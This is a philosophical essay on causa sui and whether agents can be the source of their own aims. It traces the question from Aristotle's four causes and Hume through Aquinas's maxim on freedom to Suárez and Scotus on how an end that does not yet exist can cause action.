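# Agents as causes of themselves through their own aims: causa sui from the Schoolmen and Spinoza to later accounts of self-determination

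## Causes, ends and the idea of being one's own cause

*Causa sui* is a Latin phrase that usually means "cause of itself", though some medieval authors used it to mean "for its own sake". Philosophers have described God, free persons and living organisms as, in some sense, their own causes. For agents, which act in pursuit of aims, the question is whether they can be the source of their own aims, and whether that would require them to cause themselves.

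Most people readily count their actions as their own but are less sure about the aims behind them. Some aims come from upbringing and others from biology, and a religious believer may trace all of them to a creator. If every aim a person has came from such a source, then perhaps the person only carries out a plan that started elsewhere. But an agent that supplied its own aims would seem to need to exist, and to have aims already, before it could supply any.

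How serious that difficulty is depends on what "cause" means, and the word once had a much wider meaning than it has now.

### Aristotle's four causes

In the *Physics*, Aristotle observes that people do not think they know a thing until they have grasped the "why" of it, and he distinguishes four kinds of cause. The material cause is what a thing is made from and still consists of, such as the bronze of a statue. The formal cause is the thing's nature or essence, such as the 2:1 ratio that makes an octave an octave. The efficient cause is the source of a change, such as a father, who is the cause of his child, or a person who gives advice. The final cause (from the Latin *finis*, "end") is that for the sake of which something exists or someone does something. Aristotle's example is a man who walks to be healthy. People who say he is walking for his health think they have given the cause.

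Calling health a cause of walking may make more sense to a modern reader if we think of a cause as whatever answers a why-question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* suggests this reading, in which each of the four causes answers a different question: what is it made of, what is it, where did the change come from, and what is its good? The entry cautions that Aristotle thought of causes as things in the world that explain other things in the world, not as mere ways of talking. People can cite a cause in an explanation because it already plays that explanatory role.

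The four answers are compatible. The bronze and the sculptor's art are both causes of the statue, one as its material and the other as the source of the change. Human actions also have more than one kind of cause. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that the origin of an action, "its efficient, not its final cause", is choice, and that choice comes from desire together with reasoning towards an end. When someone walks for the sake of health, the efficient cause of the walk is therefore their choice to set out, and the final cause is health.

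Aristotle observes in the *Physics* that hard work causes fitness and fitness causes hard work. This would sound circular if both were causes in the same way, but the work brings the fitness about, while the fitness is what the work is for. Two things can therefore cause each other if they do so in different ways.

A final cause does not have to be a thought in anyone's mind. Aristotle held that front teeth grow sharp and back teeth broad for the sake of biting and chewing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this explanation makes no mention of beliefs or desires. He reasoned that if the match between an animal's teeth and its needs were a coincidence, it should not recur regularly, generation after generation. He offered this as the best explanation available to him and did not claim to have proved that nature has ends. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* article *Final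 Causality* adds a distinction that is important for deciding whose aim an agent serves. Wheat has an end of its own, which is to grow into a mature plant, but the same growth can also serve an end outside the wheat, because farmers grow it to feed people.

### How "cause" came to mean efficient cause

In ordinary English today, a cause is something that makes something else happen, as a spark causes a fire or a virus causes a fever. This is roughly Aristotle's efficient cause. In this sense, the bronze a statue is made of is not a cause of the statue, and the health someone hopes to gain by walking is not a cause of the walk. English keeps one trace of the older usage in phrases such as "she gave her life to the cause", where the cause is an aim.

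Aristotle and the medieval philosophers who followed him used the word "cause" more broadly. According to *Final Causality*, they counted as a cause anything a thing depends on in any way for its existence, and an agent acting from outside was only one instance. In the article's account, the meaning narrowed in the later Middle Ages, when William of Ockham's followers treated "final causality" as just a name for the efficient cause considered as producing an effect. It narrowed further when Galileo and Francis Bacon denied final causes.

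Hume later gave the most explicit argument for keeping only one kind of cause, in *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He looked for what in experience gives people the idea of one thing's producing another. In any single case he found only that the first thing comes before the second and lies next to it. Over many cases he found that things like the first regularly go with things like the second, and that the mind, once used to the pattern, passes from one to the other. He therefore defined a cause as an object "precedent and contiguous to another", where all similar objects stand in the same relation. He concluded that all causes are efficient, since constant conjunction makes a cause efficient and without it there is no cause at all, and that the old list of formal, material and final causes therefore has no foundation.

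This conclusion depends on Hume's definition of a cause. Someone who takes a cause to be whatever answers a why-question can accept everything Hume reports about experience and still think that "to be healthy" explains the walk. Under Hume's definition, that explanation has to be read differently. Health comes after the walking, if it comes at all, so a follower of Hume will say that the *wish* for health caused the walk, and a wish that exists beforehand and sets a person moving is an efficient cause. The definition also rules out self-causation, because it requires a cause to come before its effect and to be a different object from it, and nothing can come before itself or be different from itself.

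### Means, aims and last ends

An aim, or "end" in older translations, is what an agent pursues. A means is whatever the agent does or uses for the sake of an aim. Aristotle's list of means to health includes slimming, drugs and surgical instruments, some of which are activities and others tools.

Aims often serve further aims. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* opens with such a chain: people make bridles for the sake of horsemanship, and cavalry ride for the sake of winning wars. In the next chapter, *The end is the good*, he argues that any such chain has to stop. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on forever and desire would be empty, with nothing in particular to want. A last end is an aim at which a chain stops. An agent pursues it for its own sake and pursues other things for the sake of it. The argument shows that each chain needs a stopping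 place, but not that all of a person's chains stop at the same one, and Aristotle introduces the single highest good with an "if".

In deliberation, as Aristotle describes it, a person takes an aim as given and works backwards along these chains. Health would come from exercise, exercise from walking, and walking from putting on a pair of shoes now. The search ends at something the person can do at once, and the action begins there. On this account, people do not deliberate about the aim itself. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. Wish sets the end and choice concerns the means, as when people wish to be healthy and choose the acts that will make them so.

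That claim needs some care, because the Greek phrase translated as "means" covers anything that contributes to an end. Scholars have disputed whether it allows for reasoning about what an end such as happiness consists in. A doctor can also ask whether to practise medicine at all, but then the doctor is treating medicine as a way to some further aim, perhaps a living or a useful life, and takes that aim as given. Deliberation of this sort can change which aim is taken as given, but it is much harder to see how it could proceed without taking some aim as given.

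### Four things that might be self-caused

Calling an agent its own cause could mean that it causes its own existence, actions, character or aims. An argument for or against one of these claims may not apply to the others.

The most extreme claim is that an agent causes its own existence. The claim that an agent causes its own actions is the most familiar, and for Aristotle it is hardly controversial. He counts an act as compulsory when its moving principle lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. An act is voluntary when the moving principle is in the agent and the agent knows the circumstances. By this standard, animals and small children act voluntarily, although they do not deliberate and so do not choose.

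Character is a harder case, because people do seem to shape their settled dispositions, such as courage or laziness, through what they repeatedly do. Scholars dispute whether Aristotle thought this makes people fully responsible for their characters. Ott, in *Aristotle and Plato on Character*, remarks that little about the relevant chapter is uncontroversial, and lists several commentators who argue that, despite appearances, Aristotle did not think so. The dispute also bears on aims, because Aristotle says that people's ideas of what is noble and pleasant depend on their state of character. If character determines what looks worth pursuing, an agent that did not make its character may not have set its aims either.

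A person can originate an action without originating the aim it serves. Suppose a woman starts walking to work because her doctor has told her that it would be good for her heart. The action is her own, because nobody forced her, she weighed walking against swimming, she picked the route and she could have taken the bus. The doctor's advice influenced her, and Aristotle would count the doctor as an efficient cause of a sort, but she judged the advice for herself. She did not, however, decide to want to be healthy. Like nearly everybody, she found herself with that wish, and she was already relying on it when she chose to walk. If someone asks why she cares about her health, she may say that she wants to see her children grow up, which is another wish she found herself with.

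Aristotle thought it absurd to say that the things people aim at force them to act from outside, a view that might suggest that even a person's walking is not really her own. If pleasant and noble objects forced people in this way, he argued, every act would be compulsory, since everyone does everything for the sake of such objects. He added that people find it painful to act under compulsion, but pleasant to act for something pleasant or noble. The argument will not persuade someone who is ready to accept that every act *is* compulsory. It does show that being drawn by an aim differs from being carried by a wind, and that an action can belong to an agent even when the origin of its aim is an open question.

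### The priority objection

The standard case against self-causation concerns efficient causes. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, stated it in the second of his five arguments for the existence of God. In the translation given in Cartwright's *The Second Way* (1996), nothing can be an efficient cause of itself, because "such a thing would be prior to itself, which is impossible". A university teaching handout headed *To prove* sets out the steps. If A causes itself, then A is prior to itself, because a cause is prior to whatever it causes. But nothing is prior to itself, so nothing causes itself.

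The objection depends on what "prior" means. Commentators, as Aquinas Online's *Second Way* reports, take Aquinas to mean that the thing would have to exist before it existed. However, it is not obviously true that a cause must come before its effect in time. Aristotle held that a cause actually at work exists at the same time as its effect. A builder, for example, is building a house for exactly as long as the house is going up. The objection can survive without a gap in time, because a thing has to exist in order to produce anything. To produce its own existence, it would already need the existence it was supposed to provide. *Final Causality* similarly argues that a thing cannot produce itself or give what it does not yet have.

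Aquinas's argument for God also includes the premise that a series of efficient causes cannot go back for ever, which readers have found far more doubtful. The objection to self-causation does not depend on this premise. Cartwright shows that if endless series are impossible, then so is self-causation, since a thing that caused itself would generate the endless series A, A, A and so on. But an endless series of different causes is still possible even if nothing causes itself, and Aquinas allowed elsewhere that a line of fathers and sons might in principle go back without a first. A person can therefore reject self-causation without having a view about whether the world had a beginning.

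The same reasoning rules out two things producing each other. If A produced B and B produced A, each would be prior to the other and therefore to itself. Aristotle's example of hard work and fitness avoids this problem because hard work produces fitness, while fitness causes hard work only as its aim.

The objection applies most directly to existence. It does not count against the claim that people cause their own actions, because a walker exists before the walk and is distinct from it. It also does not rule out people working to change their character or aims, since an earlier state of the person then brings about a later one. It still applies to the character and aims an agent starts with, because the agent would have to choose them on the basis of some character and aims it already had.

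George Holmes Howison, an American philosopher writing around 1900, agreed that efficient causation could never yield a free being, but proposed that an ideal could. He argued that a free mind acts only from attraction to its own ideal, its conception of what it would be if it were complete, and that this ideal is the mind's final cause. Because such a mind supplies its own aim, Howison called it "self-supplying" and *causa sui*, or "cause of itself".

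## The free person who exists for his own sake: Aristotle and Aquinas

Howison took the phrase *causa sui* partly from the Schoolmen, the philosophers and theologians of the medieval universities. Thomas Aquinas, the best known of them, used it in a maxim about freedom, *liber est causa sui*, usually translated as "the free is the cause of itself". The maxim comes from Aristotle's remark that a free man exists for his own sake, which does not mean that he produces himself.

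### Aristotle's free man

In the first book of the *Metaphysics*, which the *Aristotle Bilingual Anthology* prints in Greek and in W. D. Ross's English, Aristotle argues that philosophy began in wonder. People puzzled first over obvious difficulties and later over the moon, the sun, the stars and the origin of the universe, and they did so only once they had almost everything they needed for life and comfort. He concludes that they wanted knowledge for itself and not for some further use. Just as people call a man free "who exists for his own sake and not for another's", he says, philosophy is the only free science, because it alone exists for its own sake.

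In Aristotle's society, the opposite of a free man was a slave, whose work served a master. Aristotle's comparison of a free man with a science shows that he had final causes in mind. A body of knowledge cannot move itself or choose anything, so if a man and a science can be free in the same way, their freedom must concern what they are *for*, not the power to move themselves.

Aristotle does not build a theory on the remark. Walsh (1997), in *Aristotle's Conception of Freedom*, points out that Aristotle never explicitly defines freedom in the *Nicomachean Ethics* or the *Politics*, so readers have to piece his view together from passages on topics such as natural slavery and democracy. Medieval readers, however, treated the sentence in the *Metaphysics* as a definition.

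### Two readings of one Latin word

Aristotle's Greek for "for his own sake" is *hautou heneka*, and the Latin version has *causa* in place of *heneka* ("for the sake of"). Peiró Pérez and Zorroza (2014) explain in *La noción de libertad como causa sui en Tomás de Aquino* that the meaning then depends on the grammatical case. In the ablative, *causa* means "for the sake of", as in *honoris causa* ("for the sake of honour"). In the nominative, it means "cause". The two forms are spelled the same, so *liber est qui sui causa est* can mean either that a free person exists for his own sake or that he is the cause of himself.

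Reading *causa* as an ablative is faithful to Aristotle. Some medieval authors began to read it as a nominative, and they took the maxim to describe a free person chiefly as the producer of his own acts.

Aquinas's wording often requires reading *causa* as nominative. In the *Summa contra Gentiles*, he starts from the maxim that whatever is not *sibi causa agendi*, "a cause to itself of acting", does not act freely. Here *causa* can only be the noun "cause". He then argues that things that act only when others move them are not causes of their own acting, so only things that move themselves can be free.

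But in his commentary on Paul's second letter to the Corinthians, which Peiró and Zorroza also quote, Aquinas writes that a free person is *causa sui* and a slave is *causa domini*. Reading *causa* as an ablative gives the sensible claim that a slave exists for his master's sake, whereas the nominative would absurdly make the slave the cause of his master. Aquinas then infers that whoever acts from himself acts freely, and that whoever acts because another moves him does not. His "therefore" takes him from what a person exists for to where the person's action comes from.

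In a 2011 article on the maxim, J. A. Spiering argues that Aquinas intended both meanings, that a free agent's actions come from the agent and that they are for the agent's own sake. Peiró and Zorroza quote this view with approval but go further, holding that the meaning concerning purpose comes first and includes the others. They reason that a human act's end does more than its origin to make it the kind of act it is.

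The passages support Spiering's claim better than the stronger one. In his commentary on the letter to Titus, Aquinas states the maxim and immediately lists final, formal and efficient causes, which suggests that he thought it applied to more than one of them. But when he defends free choice in the *Summa Theologiae*, he explains the maxim only as a claim about moving oneself to act and does not mention purpose.

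### Free in acting but not in existing

A free person does not create himself on either reading. Peiró and Zorroza count 63 uses of *causa sui* in Aquinas's works. Aquinas accepts the phrase when discussing human freedom and rejects it elsewhere. In his commentary on Peter Lombard's *Sentences*, he says both that a free person is *causa sui* and that nothing is *causa sui ipsius*, "the cause of its very self". Spiering reconciles the two statements by saying that what is free is the cause of itself in acting but not in being.

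The priority objection rules out causing one's own existence, and Aquinas applies it even to God. Cúnsulo (2013), in *¿El ser humano es causa sui?*, quotes the argument from the *Summa contra Gentiles*. If God's existence were something over and above his essence, it would need a cause to join it to him. That cause could not be his essence, because God would then cause his own existence, which is impossible. It could not be anything else either, because God would then not be the first cause. Aquinas concludes that God's existence is the same as his essence and has no cause. Descartes and Spinoza, by contrast, would later call God the cause of himself.

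A person has more control over his character than over his existence, but less than over his actions. In another passage of the *Sentences* commentary, Aquinas says that a person cannot bring himself into being by acting, but can cause his own corruption by sinning and, in a way, his own cleansing by making amends.

### Judging one's own judgement

Animals also move themselves, so Aquinas wanted to show that human beings do so in a fuller sense. He does this in *De Veritate*, a collection of his disputed questions, by comparing different kinds of thing. In Cúnsulo's account of the comparison, a stone falls naturally but does not start that movement itself. An animal starts its own movements by a kind of judgement, but nature fixes that judgement, which is why animals of one species all act in much the same way. A human being knows what an end is, what the means to it are and how those means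 lead to it. People can also judge their own judgements. Aquinas therefore calls a human being *causa sui in iudicando*, "cause of himself in judging".

In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition), Aquinas gives the example of a sheep that sees a wolf. The sheep judges by instinct, without comparing anything, that it should flee. A shepherd seeing the same wolf might run, fight, call the dogs, or decide that the flock matters more than the danger. Aquinas likens such reasoning to debate and rhetoric, in which a speaker can argue for opposite conclusions. Because reason does not tie a person to one conclusion about what to do, the person has *liberum arbitrium*, the power of free choice.

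According to Cúnsulo, Aquinas did not think that acting for an end was enough to show this power, because nature can supply the end. The absence of force was not enough either, since a stone falls without anybody forcing it. The sheep aims to stay alive and runs on its own initiative, but it cannot ask whether running is the right thing to do.

In *The Indetermination of Reason and the Role of the Will*, Wang (2008) examines how much this ability leaves for a person to settle. Wang emphasises Aquinas's claim that reason can find something good in any particular thing and also some respect in which it falls short, so there is always a reason to choose it and a reason to refuse it. Wang imagines a woman who wants a salary and could earn one as a teacher or as a car mechanic. Either job would give her what she wants, so her aim doesn't determine which she should take. She settles the matter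 by accepting one and, on Wang's reading, this changes her aim. If she chooses teaching, she makes its particular benefits part of her aim, along with the salary.

If Wang is right, choosing means can also make an aim more definite. The woman who first wanted an income ends up wanting to teach, and nobody else decided that for her. But she did not choose her wish for an income in this way, just as the woman who walks to work did not choose her wish to be healthy.

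### Moving oneself and serving another's purpose

The two readings of the maxim describe two kinds of freedom that do not always occur together. In *A Free Culture*, Cuddeback explains that people are free in the order of efficient causes when they move themselves to act, and free in the order of final causes when they exist for themselves and not for another. He observes that when Aristotle and Aquinas discuss slavery, they focus less on whether the slave's actions come from the slave's own desires than on the fact that the master does not rule the slave for the slave's own sake.

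Aquinas held that even slaves and subjects act by free will, as *Free to Be Human* notes. An enslaved steward who runs his master's estate, for example, decides what to plant, when to harvest and whom to send to market, and his judgement is as free as anyone's. But the harvest and the skill he uses to produce it are both for the master. He is *causa sui* in the sense that he moves himself, but not in the sense that he exists for his own sake. A small child is closer to the opposite case, since her parents direct most of what she does but do so for her sake.

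Aquinas's step in the Corinthians commentary from existing for oneself to acting from oneself is therefore less straightforward than his wording suggests. It is more plausible if acting from oneself requires more than making a choice. Cuddeback, drawing on the twentieth-century Thomist Jacques Maritain, gives the example of someone who obeys a law only out of fear of punishment. That person chooses to obey, but against his own desires. Aquinas similarly contrasts fear with love in another passage that Peiró and Zorroza quote. He says that whoever acts out of love acts as if from himself, because his own inclination moves him.

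We cannot tell whose purpose an action serves just from an account of where the action comes from. A devoted servant might love his master's projects and work for them gladly. His inclinations would then be his own, but he would still be working for someone else.

Cuddeback also takes freedom in the order of final causes to be more than the absence of a master. He finds its highest form in contemplation, because Aquinas held that people seek contemplation most for its own sake and do everything else for the sake of it. This links the maxim back to Aristotle's free science, which people pursue only for its own sake.

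### The patient who wills to be healed

So far Aquinas has assumed that people can move themselves to will something. He takes up an old objection to this in the *Summa* (New Advent's *Question 9. That which moves the will*). A mover must actually be in the relevant state, while the thing it moves is only capable of being in that state. For example, fire, which is hot, heats wood, which could be hot. Nothing can be both actually and only potentially the same thing in the same respect, so it seems that nothing, including the will, can move itself.

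Aquinas replies that the will moves itself in one respect and is moved in another. Someone who knows the principles of geometry can work out a theorem and so bring himself from being able to know it to knowing it. Similarly, someone who already wills an end can bring himself to will the means. In Aquinas's example, a sick man who wills to be healed reflects on how he could recover, concludes that a physician could heal him, and then wills to see one. His actual willing of health has moved him to a new act of willing. In this account the man moves himself by willing, so the will is not a second agent inside him.

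Aquinas also separates two ways in which something can move the will. The intellect presents health to the man as good, and so determines *what* he wills. That he actually wills it, when he might have willed nothing, is a different matter, and here the will moves itself by way of an end. (How an end can cause anything before it exists is a further puzzle that later Scholastics worked on.)

This explains how the man came to will the physician, but it does not explain how he came to will health. Aquinas argues that the man cannot have been responsible for the whole series:

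1. The man did not always actually will to be healed, so at some point he began to.
2. Anything that goes from not acting to acting needs something to move it.
3. If he moved himself to will health, he did it by deliberating, and deliberation starts from something a person already wills.
4. The same question then arises about that earlier willing, and the series cannot go back for ever.
5. Something other than his own will must therefore have moved him to his first act of willing.

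The fourth step is safer here than the similar premise in Aquinas's argument for God. Deliberation takes time and a human life has a beginning, so no one can have an endless series of past deliberations. The second step is easier to doubt, because a person's first wish might arise without anything moving it. That would rule out an outside mover, but the person would no more have brought about the wish than if it had come from God.

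Aquinas argues that the first mover of the will has to act on the will itself, and that only God can do this. Ordinary outside influences work differently. When people feel cold, they begin to want a fire, but in his view the cold only presents something to want. It does not give them the power of wanting or set that power going. A man can throw a stone upwards, but this movement is not natural to the stone, because the man did not give the stone its nature. The stone's fall is natural, and it comes from whatever made the stone heavy. Willing resembles the fall in coming from within, so nothing outside a person can cause it except the cause of the will. Aquinas identifies this cause as God because God alone creates rational souls, and because only God, as the universal good, could give the will its inclination to good in general.

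Unlike the regress, those two reasons depend on Aquinas's theology. A reader could accept that nobody chooses their first wants and suppose that human biology supplies them. Aquinas's answer was that the will is immaterial and that no body can act on it directly, but this will not persuade anyone who thinks that brains do the willing.

The argument also limits what people can choose. They naturally desire happiness as their last end, and Aquinas says that this desire is not subject to free choice. Hoffmann and Michon (2017), in *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism*, explain that, for Aquinas, people can will only what they understand to be good, and happiness looks good from every point of view. Almost everything else looks good from one point of view and deficient from another, so people can choose or reject it. But they also necessarily will anything they regard as indispensable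 for happiness.

Having happiness as an unchosen last end still leaves people some freedom, because "happiness" does not specify what a happy life consists of. Aquinas says that God moves people to good in general, and that they could not will anything without this motion, but that each person "determines himself by his reason to will this or that" (New Advent translation). People can also choose wrongly, because what they settle on may only appear good.

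### Whether the person's aims are their own

Aquinas saw that all this might seem to take freedom away, and he used the maxim to state the difficulty. What is free is the cause of itself, so anything moved by another is not free. But God moves the will, so human beings seem to have no free will.

Aquinas replies that a free cause need not be a first cause. One thing can cause another without being its first cause, and a person can move himself without being the first cause of his movement. God moves natural things without making their actions any less natural. Likewise, he moves people without making their actions any less voluntary. He causes those actions to be voluntary, because he works in each thing "according to its own nature".

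The comparison with other causes answers the objection as stated. A match really does light a fire even though somebody struck it, and a person may likewise originate a choice even though God moves the person. But the match isn't free, so human freedom must require something more. In a passage that Cúnsulo quotes from *De Potentia*, another set of disputed questions, Aquinas says that the will is master of its act because God does not fix it on a single outcome, as he does with natural things, but leaves reason and will to determine the act.

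It is harder to understand how one act can depend wholly on God and still leave something for the person to determine. Hoffmann and Michon, who defend Aquinas on most points, concede that his explanation of how God and the person are both sources of the act is "not very developed". In their terms, God is the absolutely ultimate source of what a person does, and the person can be the ultimate source among created causes.

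Aquinas also argues that nobody can force a person to will something. One person can make another *do* a thing against their will, but making them *will* it against their will would mean making them will and not will the same thing at once. This shows that God cannot move the will by force, but it does not show that the resulting aim is the person's own. People won over by a skilled propagandist also want what he has led them to want, and feel no resistance. Aquinas therefore needs his further claim that God, unlike the propagandist, gave people the nature from which they act. This raises the question, for made agents in general, of whether getting their nature from a maker leaves their aims intact or threatens them even more.

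Particular aims, such as the wish to teach, raise a separate doubt. Since Aquinas's own time, some readers have thought that, on his account, people's judgements determine their choices, so that they do not control what they choose. If that is right, the teacher's aim depends on how teaching happened to look to her, which may depend on her upbringing or temperament. Aquinas considers a similar objection, that how an end seems to people depends on what they are like, and that nature makes them that way. He replies that bodily temperament, habits and passions do incline people, but that people can use reason to judge these inclinations, and can acquire habits or keep themselves from acquiring them. Hoffmann and Michon add that for Aquinas practical reasoning never forces a conclusion, because a person can always go back and change a premise or add one. This makes it plausible that people have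 some say over their particular aims. It does not give them a say over the desire for happiness, since they rely on that desire whenever they ask which inclinations to follow.

Aquinas has a stronger answer to Aristotle's original question, which was whether a person exists for himself or for another. The last end that God gives people is their own happiness. A slave's labour benefits the master, but a person who pursues happiness pursues their own good, wherever the desire came from. So a person can receive an aim from someone else without becoming the other's tool. Aquinas also thinks that people are parts of a larger whole and have a place in its good. Cuddeback reports that, for Aquinas, people serve this whole for their own sake, because they carry out its principal action.

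The hardest case for Aquinas is grace. He says that God usually moves people only to good in general, but sometimes moves particular people to will some definite good. Then the particular aim also comes from God, and little seems left for the person to determine. Aquinas maintains that the Holy Spirit leads such people as free persons and not as slaves, because the Spirit makes them love God and they act from that love. Cuddeback explains that this love agrees with the "natural order" of their wills, and that a bad desire, however long someone has had it, is less truly the person's own. By this standard, an aim is someone's own because it suits their nature, even if someone else put it there. A wish that a person formed alone and has held for years may therefore count as less their own than a love they received yesterday, and a reader who does not share Aquinas's view of human nature has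 little reason to accept that.

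## How an end that does not yet exist can cause an action: Suárez and Scotus

Howison's ideal depicts the completed mind, which does not exist yet. The objects of more modest aims do not exist yet either. Aquinas's sick man sends for a physician for the sake of health while he is still ill. If health is a cause of his action, then something that does not exist seems to cause something that does.

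Medieval philosophers argued for centuries about how an end that does not yet exist can cause an action. One of the longest discussions comes from Francisco Suárez, a Spanish Jesuit of the late sixteenth century, who devoted 16 of his 54 *Metaphysical Disputations* to causes (Schmid, 2022, *Francisco Suárez on Causation*).

### Before it exists or after

Suárez's twenty-third disputation, *De causa finali in communi* ("On the Final Cause in General"), begins with six reasons to doubt that an end is a real cause. One is a dilemma. A real cause must contribute something to its effect, and an end would have to do so either before it exists or once it does. Before it exists, it can contribute nothing, because a thing must exist in order to do anything. Once it exists, the agent has stopped acting, so there is nothing left for it to cause. For example, a sick man seeking health does not yet have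 the health that is supposed to move him, and once he is well he no longer needs a physician.

Another of the six doubts is that an end would have to cause itself. The cure produces health, and health is also the aim of the cure. So if health causes the cure, it seems to cause its own existence, which looks impossible. Aristotle's example of hard work and fitness escaped the priority objection only because fitness causes the work as its aim, so the objection stands if an aim cannot really be a cause.

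John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan theologian who died in 1308, had already discussed a similar dilemma. Robert Pasnau's essay in *Ancient and Medieval Theories of Intentionality* (2001) sets out Scotus's version. If an end already exists, the agent has achieved it and has nothing left to pursue. If it does not exist, it cannot cause anything. Spinoza later made a related complaint, that final causes turn the order of nature upside down.

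### First in intention, last in execution

Aquinas had dealt with the problem in two sentences. The first objection in the second part of his *Summa Theologiae* is that a cause naturally comes first, whereas an end comes last, as its name suggests. He replies that an end is last in execution but, in Pasnau's translation, "still comes first in the agent's thoughts". A sick man, for example, begins deliberating with health as his aim and becomes healthy only after he has acted.

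On one reading of this reply, which Pasnau calls "concessive", future health causes nothing. The thought of health causes the action, and since the man has that thought before he acts, the dilemma disappears on this reading. A Humean would say much the same about the man's wish.

Pasnau doubts that Aquinas meant this. In a short work on the principles of nature, Aquinas says that the end itself is the cause of whatever acts as an efficient cause, though it works only through the agent's thought of it. Pasnau finds a fuller version of the idea in Avicenna, the Persian philosopher of the early eleventh century. If you go somewhere to meet a friend, the final cause is the meeting. The meeting has not happened yet, but Avicenna held that the forms of things exist in the mind that thinks of them, so in a sense the meeting already exists in your mind. It can then cause its own coming into existence.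 Scotus adopted this answer. He said that an end has "objective existence", the existence a thing has as an object of thought, and he counted this as a kind of real existence.

This answer works only if the meeting in your mind and the meeting in the world are in some way the same thing. A reader who thinks a thought is merely *about* a meeting will say that only the thought exists beforehand, which is the concessive reading again.

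The twelfth-century philosopher Averroës distinguished the causes differently, using the example of a public bath. In *Teleology in the Later Middle Ages*, Pasnau (2020) explains that for Averroës the bath in the bather's mind is an efficient cause, since it produces the desire and the walk. The final cause is the bath in the town, which the bather wants to get into. Pasnau considers the dispute mainly verbal, because everyone agreed that people want the real bath and go to it because they have some conception of it. They disagreed largely over which of the two to call the final cause.

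### How much of an end is missing

Suárez thought the usual answer, that an end causes an action while existing only in thought, was too general. He pointed out that an end has several parts, most of which may already exist.

The sick man wants health for himself. Health is the end he wants to obtain, and he is the end *for whom* he wants it. Suárez says that the complete end is therefore the healthy man, and the man, at least, exists while he is still ill. The thing pursued can also exist beforehand. A miser's gold exists before he obtains it, and God exists before religious people act for his sake.

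The *attainment* of the end, such as the miser's possession of the gold, is what does not exist yet. The other half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because an end can go on causing things after the agent has attained it. When the sick man recovers, his health causes him to enjoy being well, and for Suárez enjoyment is an act of the will, not just a feeling. One difficult case remains, in which an unattained end causes someone to want to attain it.

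### Metaphorical motion

Aristotle had remarked that health is active only metaphorically, and many of his followers used the term "metaphorical motion" for the way an end causes. *Motio Metaphorica* (2025) notes that the term's meaning was open to discussion, and Suárez considered several interpretations. He held that the motion is metaphorical because the end attracts and does not push or produce anything. But he insisted that the attraction is real and that the end is a true cause.

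According to Suárez, an end can move people to act only if they first make a judgement about it. They cannot seek something they have never heard of, and merely picturing it is not enough. A sick man must judge that health would be good for him and that it would be good to want it here and now. Suárez compares this judgement to nearness in space. Fire must be near wood to burn it, but the nearness does not do the burning. In the same way, the man's judgement allows health to attract him, but it is not what attracts him.

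Suárez argues that the end causes nothing before the man wants health. A cause that is actually causing must be causing something, and until then nothing in the man's will has changed. Suárez is replying to some philosophers who thought that a good pulls on the will as soon as a person recognises it, and that the will then gives in to the pull or resists it.

Then the man wants to be well. This act of wanting has two causes. His will is the efficient cause, because it produces the act, and health is the final cause, because it attracts him. Suárez thinks there is a single act that depends on both, each in its own way, rather than two events, a pull from the end and a response from the will. He credits William of Ockham with the clearest earlier statement of this view, that for an end to move an agent is simply for the agent to love it, or to love something else for its sake.

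The man then chooses a physician and sends a messenger. Health is also the final cause of these steps, because he would not want either if he did not want to be well.

Suárez answers the dilemma by saying that while the man is ill, health exists only in his thoughts, but its causal influence consists in a real act of will depending on health. He argues that this influence must be more than the thinking, since a person can think about an end, and even about how attractive it is, without being moved to want it.

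He also has an answer to the question about the bath. The end moves people by the reality they expect it to have, and their knowledge of it is only a necessary condition. Someone who wants health does not want to think about health, and no amount of thinking about it will satisfy him. (A person who wants to contemplate some truth is an exception, because there the thinking is the end.)

This is a good argument about what people want, but it less clearly settles what causes them to want it. Suárez accepts that an end can move someone even if it never comes about, or never could, as long as the person believes it is possible. Such an end has no reality of its own with which to move anyone, but Suárez replies that people who are mistaken in this way are still drawn by a genuine kind of good. A man who wants to steal so that he can give to the poor is drawn by the goodness of mercy and is wrong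 only in thinking that he will find it in the theft. But if the goodness is not in the theft, it is hard to see how it moves the man except through his mistaken thought.

### An end that causes itself

Suárez later returns to the doubt about self-causation and, surprisingly, accepts without absurdity that an end causes itself. The priority objection rules this out for efficient causes, but a final cause needs to exist only in thought. So a thing, as someone thinks of it, can cause itself to exist in reality.

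In this sense *causa sui* literally means "cause of itself", but Suárez adds that an end never causes itself directly. Health can bring about health only through the man's desire, his choices and what he does to get well. This causation also always involves something the end does not cause, namely the person for whom the man wants health.

Health, not the man, causes itself here. The man existed before he wanted to recover, and his own powers and the physician's produce the recovery. But the complete end is the man himself in a healthy state, so it would be fair to say that a better condition of himself moves him. This comes close to Howison's ideal, but it does not establish his further claim that the mind is the source of its ideal, since the sick man did not make health good for him, and any sick person might want the same thing.

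Suárez's theory helps with a problem that Aquinas left about first wants. Some of Suárez's predecessors held that the first love of an end cannot be an effect of that end, because people do things *for* an end out of some earlier love for it, and there is no love earlier than the first. Suárez thought that the goodness of the end is enough to attract the will for the first time, without any earlier love. A first want can therefore have a final cause even though the person did not reach it by deliberating from some other want. But according to Suárez, the will cannot move itself until some known good attracts it.

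### What the end adds to the desire

A follower of Hume will suspect that all this is a roundabout way of saying that the man's desire for health caused him to send for a physician. Suárez partly agrees, since he says that when wanting one thing prompts someone to want another, the first want is an efficient cause of the second, not a final cause. If a man wants a potion because he wants to settle his stomach, the second desire causes the first, as Hume would say.

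A case that Suárez discusses suggests a reason to call the end a cause as well as the desire. Some theologians claimed that God could make a person love something the person knew nothing about. Suárez thought this impossible, but remarked that in such a case the thing would be only the object of the love, not a cause of it. Similarly, if a drug gave people a sudden urge to visit Lisbon, the urge would have an object, but nothing about Lisbon would have attracted them. For an end to be a cause, the person has to want it because of some good they see in it. This goes beyond saying that the desire for health is directed at health, which a follower of Hume can also say.

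A follower of Hume could reply that seeing some good in Lisbon is just another efficient cause, a judgement that produces a desire. Suárez thought it more likely that judgements have no such power over the will. He argued that it would be contrary to the will's freedom if a judgement could settle by its own force what a person wills. He therefore wanted a way for a good to explain an act of will without producing it, so that the will could produce the act itself. This is the main thing his account adds, and its value depends on whether such an explanation should count as a cause.

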